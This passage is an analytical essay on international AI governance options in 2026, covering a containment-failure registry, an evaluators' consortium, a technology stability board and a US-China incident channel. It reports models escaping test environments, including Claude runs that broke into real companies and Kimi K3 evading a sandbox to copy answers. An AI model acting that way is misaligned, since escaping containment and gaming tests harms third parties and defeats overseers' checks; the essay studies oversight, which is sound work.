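An office that held many countries' capability data would attract spies, as the OPCW's headquarters did in 2018. Suppose ten countries each have a regulator with a 2 per cent chance of leaking its files within a year, and that losing one country's files costs L. The expected loss is

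10 × 0.02 × L = 0.2L

Suppose a central agency keeps copies of all ten sets and also has a 2 per cent risk. Its expected loss is 0.02 × 10L, which is again 0.2L. The regulators still have their own files, so the copies double the expected loss, and a single break-in could expose all ten sets. Spies would also try harder to get into the agency than into any one regulator.

The simplest way for a central agency to protect sensitive data is to hold less of it. In the certification scheme, the agency has no copies of test files. In the early phases of Belfield's proposal, it could rely on the institutes' conclusions and public documents. The later audits he proposes would bring more risk, though inspectors could read sensitive papers on site, as OPCW inspectors do.

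Some critics object to centralizing control over advanced AI at all. Howard, cited by Maas and Villalobos, fears it would mostly benefit the companies that already lead and any criminals willing to steal their models. Governments could reduce the first danger by giving small developers lighter duties, as thresholds for computing power already do, but that does not make theft any less rewarding.

#### The pace of treaties

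The IAEA opened in 1957. It adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, and its model agreement for full inspections followed in the early 1970s. It did not get the additional powers that states agreed on after the discoveries in Iraq until 1997. Belfield finds this history encouraging because a weak agency became a strong one step by step. Maas and Villalobos cite two critics, Sepasspour and Law, who point to the same delays, and they add that such a pace might be too slow for AI.

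So far, the evidence favours the critics. Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on their organisation's structure within six months of a global summit, but three years after the Bletchley Park summit, the organisation does not exist. The tests have also changed so fast that AISI's limits for 2025 models were too low for 2026 models.

A small group of countries could move faster and start without a treaty. Trager and colleagues point to the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe, which monitors elections and has no founding treaty, and to ICANN, the private non-profit that manages the internet's address system. Allies would also share more with each other than with rivals. But countries left out at the start may reject rules they did not help write, and Ho and colleagues warn that enlisting them later can be harder.

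### What Washington and Beijing said in autumn 2026

All these designs need the United States, which is home to most of the leading developers and to NVIDIA. On 19 November 2026 President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China, "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. He added that he would not allow anything to "control or stifle SI", short for super intelligence, his administration's preferred term for AI. He also called the technology "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management.

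Trump's speech has no legal force, and he did not mention any particular proposal. Still, his words seem hard to reconcile with an agency that could find the United States in breach of its rules. They are more compatible with voluntary testing, and the American institute has remained in the evaluation network.

The United States does cooperate with chosen partners on hardware. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports that four days before the speech, the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains. The signatories included Japan and South Korea but not the Netherlands or Taiwan, all of which Belfield counts among the states essential to chip production. The United States can evidently form a group to cooperate on chips without creating an inspectorate.

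China's leaders sound more favourable. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and offered Shanghai as its seat. In the summer of 2026 President Xi Jinping called for more laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, Daily Sabah reports. At the Shenzhen meeting he urged China and the United States to address AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But none of these reported remarks offers to let foreign inspectors examine a Chinese model or data centre. China risks little by praising international rules while the United States is certain to refuse them, so China's willingness to accept inspections remains untested.

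The two governments did agree in Shenzhen on human involvement in military decisions made with AI. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that both leaders wanted humans always to be involved. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this, so an inspector would have no written commitment to verify.

Other governments would like to go further. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the day before Trump's speech that the lack of global governance was an "enormous risk" and that it was "past time" to develop international frameworks. Canada and other countries could start the certification scheme without the United States. Suppose Larkfield makes a fifth of its €2 billion in sales in the EU, and Canada, Japan and a few more countries raise the certified markets' share of its sales to 35 per cent. The sales at risk would rise from €400 million to €700 million.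 That might persuade Larkfield to cooperate, but its home state could still forbid it from doing so. The members would then have to do without Larkfield's models or drop the penalty.

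## Proposals for narrower arrangements between governments

A government that would not admit foreign inspectors to its data centres may still agree to report a break-in, compare testing methods with a rival or let its scientists work on a joint report. By late 2026 researchers and governments had proposed or started five such arrangements. These require much less of states than a treaty agency would, and most would handle little secret data.

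| Arrangement | Data flow | Members | Powers | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' consortium | Developers open models to evaluators, who coordinate through the consortium | AI developers and outside evaluators | Sets standards, delegates tests, accredits evaluators | Developers help run the body that judges them |
| Incident registry | Organisations report AI systems that escape from tests; the registry later publishes the reports | Undecided | Sets standards and keeps records | Nobody is yet obliged to report |
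| Technology stability board | Undecided, perhaps the findings of national institutes | Undecided; Canada has raised it with the G7 | Undecided; its model, the Financial Stability Board, has none in law | Few members could compel a developer to do anything |
| US-China dialogue and channel | Warnings of serious incidents, and testing practices | Two governments | None | It can lapse when a government changes |
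| Scientific assessments | Published research goes in, a public report comes out | Independent experts | None | They come late and leave out secret results |

### A consortium of evaluators

In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) proposed a consortium of developers and outside evaluators that would decide which tests were most urgent, delegate them to accredited evaluators and produce standards. Few outside groups tested advanced models at the time. The paper listed six that were publicly known in September 2023, and its authors could name partners for only two of them, RAND and the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR.

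Part of their case is that too many organisations have to deal with each other separately. Suppose 5 developers, 6 evaluators and 10 regulators each need an understanding with every organisation outside their own group. That makes

5 × 6 + 5 × 10 + 6 × 10 = 140 relationships

If the parties all deal with one consortium instead of with each other, they need only 21 relationships. Each relationship may involve a confidentiality agreement, so this would save a lot of legal work. But a consortium that stored everything passing through it would hold confidential information from all five developers. It could avoid this by keeping only a list of who was testing what, while evaluators sent their results directly to the developer.

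Such a list would help with another problem that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, the poor allocation of effort. If three evaluators all plan to test Larkfield's model for hacking and none for biology, the consortium could redirect one of them. It should keep some overlap, though, because a second test can expose the weaknesses of the first, as the British and American tests of o1 showed.

The consortium would also coordinate responses to bad results. For example, if an evaluator found that Larkfield's model could take over a company network, other developers could check their own models for the same ability before the finding became public.

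Including developers in the consortium would help evaluators get access that only developers can give, but a developer free to choose its own evaluator may choose a lenient one. The consortium could assign evaluators instead, but then developers would have to accept testers they did not pick, and no law would make them join. Smaller companies might also distrust a body in which the leading developers set the standards. In September 2026 Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected when Anthropic's chief executive asked the US government to relax competition law so companies could work together on safety. CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) quotes him as saying that "a few companies in Silicon Valley" should not be "setting the bar". Gomez competes with those companies, but a consortium would have to answer the same complaint.

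Governments would give up almost nothing by letting their companies take part, because a company's home government could still stop foreign evaluators from using a model, as the United States did in June 2026.

### A registry of containment failures

Containment means limiting what an AI system can reach and do. Scientists from 34 countries published an open letter about it on 13 October 2026, after several models broke out of their test environments. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. About 400 people signed on the first day, and the letter had 499 signatories six days later, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026).

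dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes the three recommendations. Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks should at first disconnect them from the internet, which engineers call air gapping. Governments and experts should set up an international body to standardise safer ways of giving such models outside access, and to "record and track containment failures". Finally, organisations must report security incidents of this kind to the body, which would eventually make them public.

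The quoted recommendations give the proposed body no power to inspect a company, fine it or withdraw a model, though some news reports called it an international regulator. Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) notes that the letter does not by itself give the body legal authority over anyone. The scientists want reporting to be compulsory, so governments would have to write that duty into law.

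The best argument for a registry is that victims often do not know what has happened to them. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its Claude models had broken into real companies, because a testing partner had mistakenly left the environment connected to the internet. Two of the companies learned of the break-in from Anthropic, InfoCom reports. Reports to a registry could also help other evaluators. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, got around the limits of a test environment built on UK AISI's testing framework and copied answers from a public website. Any institute that uses the same framework would want to know how the model did this.

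In the Medicare case, Australia could have received a warning roughly four weeks before OpenAI's email if there had been a reporting deadline of a few days and one agreed address for reports.

But a registry only records what developers find. If Anthropic had checked a random tenth of its runs, it would have had a 73 per cent chance (0.9³) of missing all three break-ins. A company that looks less carefully will therefore appear safer. To make the entries comparable, each developer would have to report how many runs it had reviewed and how.

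Incident reports are also capability data. If Larkfield's agent escaped during a test and entered a hospital's computers, a full report would reveal what an unreleased model can do and which weakness it used. The word "eventually" in the letter allows a delay. Larkfield could tell the hospital immediately, send the registry a confidential report within days, and let the registry publish a version without the attack method once everyone affected had repaired their systems.

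Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. According to a Reuters report carried by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, he has argued that the recent incidents mostly reflect engineering failures, not a threat to humanity's existence. The signatories partly agree. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes the letter's description of some breaches as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". The case for a registry does not depend on who is right about existential risk, because engineering failures are the kind other engineers can most easily learn to avoid.

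Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who signed, compared the idea to the study of air accidents, from which the whole industry learns. He added that countries can share reports without adopting the same regulations. This makes a registry easier to join than most of the agencies researchers have proposed, but without China it would not be entitled to reports about Chinese models like Kimi K3.

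### A technology stability board

In September 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a global "technology stability" body along the lines of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators. Carney chaired the FSB from 2011 to 2018. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the idea with ministers from the G7 group of rich democracies on 22 September.

The idea goes back to at least August 2023, when the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, published an essay called *The AI power paradox*. One World Trust's *Beyond the paradox* describes their proposal for a "Geotechnology Stability Board", also modelled on the FSB. Solomon, then a journalist, knew of the essay early because he hosted GZERO Media's *GZERO World with Ian Bremmer Podcast* (2023) about it.

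*Technoprudentialism* (2023), from Bremmer's consultancy Eurasia Group, argues that an international body could do for AI what financial regulators try to do for finance, which is to find and reduce risks to the whole system before a crisis, without stifling growth. It claims that financial bodies operate "largely above normal politics" because everyone recognises their importance. Expecting the same for AI seems optimistic in 2026, when the US government treats its lead in the technology as something to defend against China.

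Solomon has described a more ambitious job for the board than the FSB's. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports that the board would evaluate models before release to check that they are "aligned" with what they are supposed to do. He said safe AI "will require global regulation in the sense of model testing and evaluation". Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, adds that the board would handle model release decisions and incident reports, so it could take on the registry that the scientists want.

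The FSB does not supervise banks and has no legal powers. It can work because its members do have them, so a central bank that agrees to a recommendation can impose it on banks in its own country. Few governments have comparable authority over an AI developer. If Larkfield refused to submit its model, Canada's representative on the board could complain, but Canada would have no licence it could revoke. The European Union could make demands under its AI Act, and the home state could legislate, but the other members would depend on those two.

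Solomon has not explained who would run the tests or see the results. The board could leave both to national institutes and receive only their conclusions. It could also copy the FSB's bank data hub and pool one narrow kind of data, such as a yearly count of serious safeguard failures by type.

Progress has been slow. When asked in September whether Canada was leading the effort, Solomon said it was "advocating alongside our partners" and pointed to its domestic legislation, according to Global News' *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says*. On 3 December, days after an apparent attack on Canadian government systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations, he said "we need to set something up very quickly". He did not answer directly when reporters asked whether the board was confirmed or still theoretical, according to Global News' *AI minister says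 Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

#### Britain as the tester

A board without laboratories would need an experienced institute to test models for it. Britain's AISI is a natural candidate because it already coordinates the evaluation network and has tested unreleased American models since 2024. However, the US government can interrupt AISI's access to these models, and the White House's reported request of September 2026 gave other governments reason to doubt that AISI could test on their behalf.

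CNA carried Reuters' statement that the Trump administration lifted its block on Sunday 11 October. The Telegraph's report came out the same day, so Reuters may not have had a separate source. Either way, the British government would need a lasting assurance from the United States before offering AISI's services to a wider group.

The G7 discussed one possible solution at its June summit, days after the American order against Anthropic. Under a "trusted partners" scheme, approved countries or companies outside the United States could use advanced American models to improve their cyber defences, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. A similar commitment on testing would give AISI more reliable access than a company's goodwill does. But the United States would presumably choose the partners and could drop them, and it might not let AISI share its findings with the rest of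 the board.

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent mainly technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, a difference that Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls a mismatch. Later that year, the two presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks lapsed when the American administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

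Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start again, and their officials discussed AI shortly before a summit in Washington in September. Each government published its own account afterwards.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese Foreign Ministry, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", which it says both sides agreed to use | "Artificial intelligence", though China "respects the US side's wording" |
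| Talks | A dialogue on risks and benefits, meeting next by November | A dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round in November |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | A communication mechanism |
| How it will work | No start date, responsible agency or list of incidents | No details reported |

The two texts agree on substance and differ mainly over the name. More importantly, they leave unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Before the summit, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent had given uncontrollable agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups as examples of risks the two sides had discussed, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026).

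If an agent escaped from Larkfield's test and shut down part of a Chinese port, Chinese officials might take this for an American attack and retaliate. A quick message giving the time of the incident, the affected system and the steps to stop the agent could prevent that without revealing how the agent broke in. The possible benefit, B, is very large, and the loss from a leak, L, is small.

China would still need a reason to believe the message, because a government that had launched a real attack could also call it an accident. To convince China, the American side might have to show logs of the test, which are far more sensitive than the message. The two governments could agree before a crisis on which few records would count as evidence, and perhaps on a neutral place to read them.

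#### Exchanging testing practices

The day after the summit ended, Trump set limits on sharing. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Bessent was more open to sharing on 10 November. He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but he also warned against "illusions" about their differences.

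These statements are compatible if the exchange covers methods but not results. The evaluation network's guidance on logs, tuning and scoring is already public, so American officials could discuss it with Chinese colleagues without revealing anything secret. Bessent would have a further reason to withhold test transcripts, because they consist largely of a model's output. He has accused Chinese developers of distillation, or training their models on the output of American ones, and called it "a polite scientific word for steal", according to Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

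Who attends also matters. Bessent leads for the United States, but the American testing institute belongs to the Commerce Department. If the Treasury sends trade negotiators and China sends diplomats, they can agree on a list of topics but will have trouble comparing elicitation methods.

#### What has begun

Preparatory talks took place in September, but by early December neither government had publicly confirmed that the November session of the dialogue had happened or that the incident channel was working. By contrast, China's commerce ministry gave a date, 13 November, for the first session of a Board of Trade that the two countries had also set up. Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November would advance the AI dialogue, and China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of that meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best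 option to contain chip row*. The AI talks may have started in private, but an unused or unstaffed channel would help little in an emergency.

A speaker in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) describes US-China talks on AI as resting on "mutual interest" rather than mutual trust. Mutual interest can be enough, as it was for the United States and West Germany during the cold war. It is less stable when it depends on two presidents getting on well, and the Geneva channel shows that such talks can lapse.

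### Assessments that use only public evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the Bletchley Park summit. Bengio chairs it, and 96 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated advisers, as did the UN, the EU and the OECD. A second edition followed in February 2026. The experts review published research on what AI systems can do, what harm they could cause and how people might prevent it. They do not test models or recommend particular policies.

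The UN General Assembly created a similar body in August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and cover only non-military AI. They are to summarise existing research for governments once a year, again without prescribing policy. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to two, with the United States and Paraguay against.

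A panel that holds no secrets avoids most of the problems that intelligence services face. In the sharing rule B > p × L, the loss from a leak (L) is zero, so the panel can add members without adding risk. Rivals can take part, nobody needs a security clearance, and a reader who doubts a claim can look up the study behind it. No member can use the panel to spy on another's models. Governments without a developer of their own receive the same report as everyone else.

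The panels cannot consider findings that developers and governments choose not to publish. In 2024, for instance, the British institute withheld its biology findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The panels also cannot warn anyone about a model before its release. Published evidence is probably biased as well, because a developer has more reason to publish a reassuring result than an embarrassing one.

An annual report will also often be out of date, because new models arrive every few months. Writing on the first *International AI Safety Report* ended on 5 December 2024. Fifteen days later, OpenAI announced results for a model called o3 that far exceeded earlier ones on several difficult tests, and Bengio had to add a note saying so.

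Governments could reduce both problems without giving a panel any secrets. Before publication, an institute such as AISI could compare the draft with its own unpublished results and tell the writers which conclusions were out of date, without explaining why. The writers could then soften a claim or mark it as uncertain. But they would have to trust the institute, and other countries might suspect it of steering the report. If institutes in several countries ran the same check independently, a false warning from one of them would stand out.

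### Whether to start small

Chinese scholars who favour cooperation tend to recommend modest steps. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) argues that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted in *China US launch AI dialogue* calls a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and suggests technical exchanges on evaluation, joint exercises and a way to communicate about incidents. American expectations were low too. Before the September talks, the consultant Paul Triolo predicted only some agreement on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

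Proponents hope that trust will grow as governments use these arrangements. A government that reports a minor incident and sees its partners keep the details confidential may report a more serious one next time. The growth of the Club de Berne and Tuinier's interviews with intelligence officers offer some support for this.

But a weak body can also take the place of a stronger one. Ministers who have set up a registry or a dialogue can tell voters they have dealt with the problem. The few experts available may spend their time on meetings that produce little, and members may come to value the right to refuse. In two years, the evaluation network has not agreed on a rule for sharing results. Officials already cite existing arrangements as a reason not to add others. Days before the scientists published their letter, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the AI Act was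 sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

The IAEA started small, but its founding treaty already allowed for inspections, so the agency could expand its work as states accepted more. The Geneva channel had no such basis and disappeared. The powers a body is given for later use therefore seem more important than how much it does in its first year.

One advantage of the registry is that governments could give it a legal basis without creating new international powers. The EU's AI Act already includes a reporting duty, and Australia is considering one. Governments could remove the attack methods from the reports they receive and send the rest to the registry. EU officials would first need a confidentiality arrangement with the registry.

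The founding agreement could also set a date for a review. If journalists and victims had by then uncovered many incidents that had never been reported to the registry, members would have evidence that they needed a stronger duty to report or a right to inspect developers' test logs.
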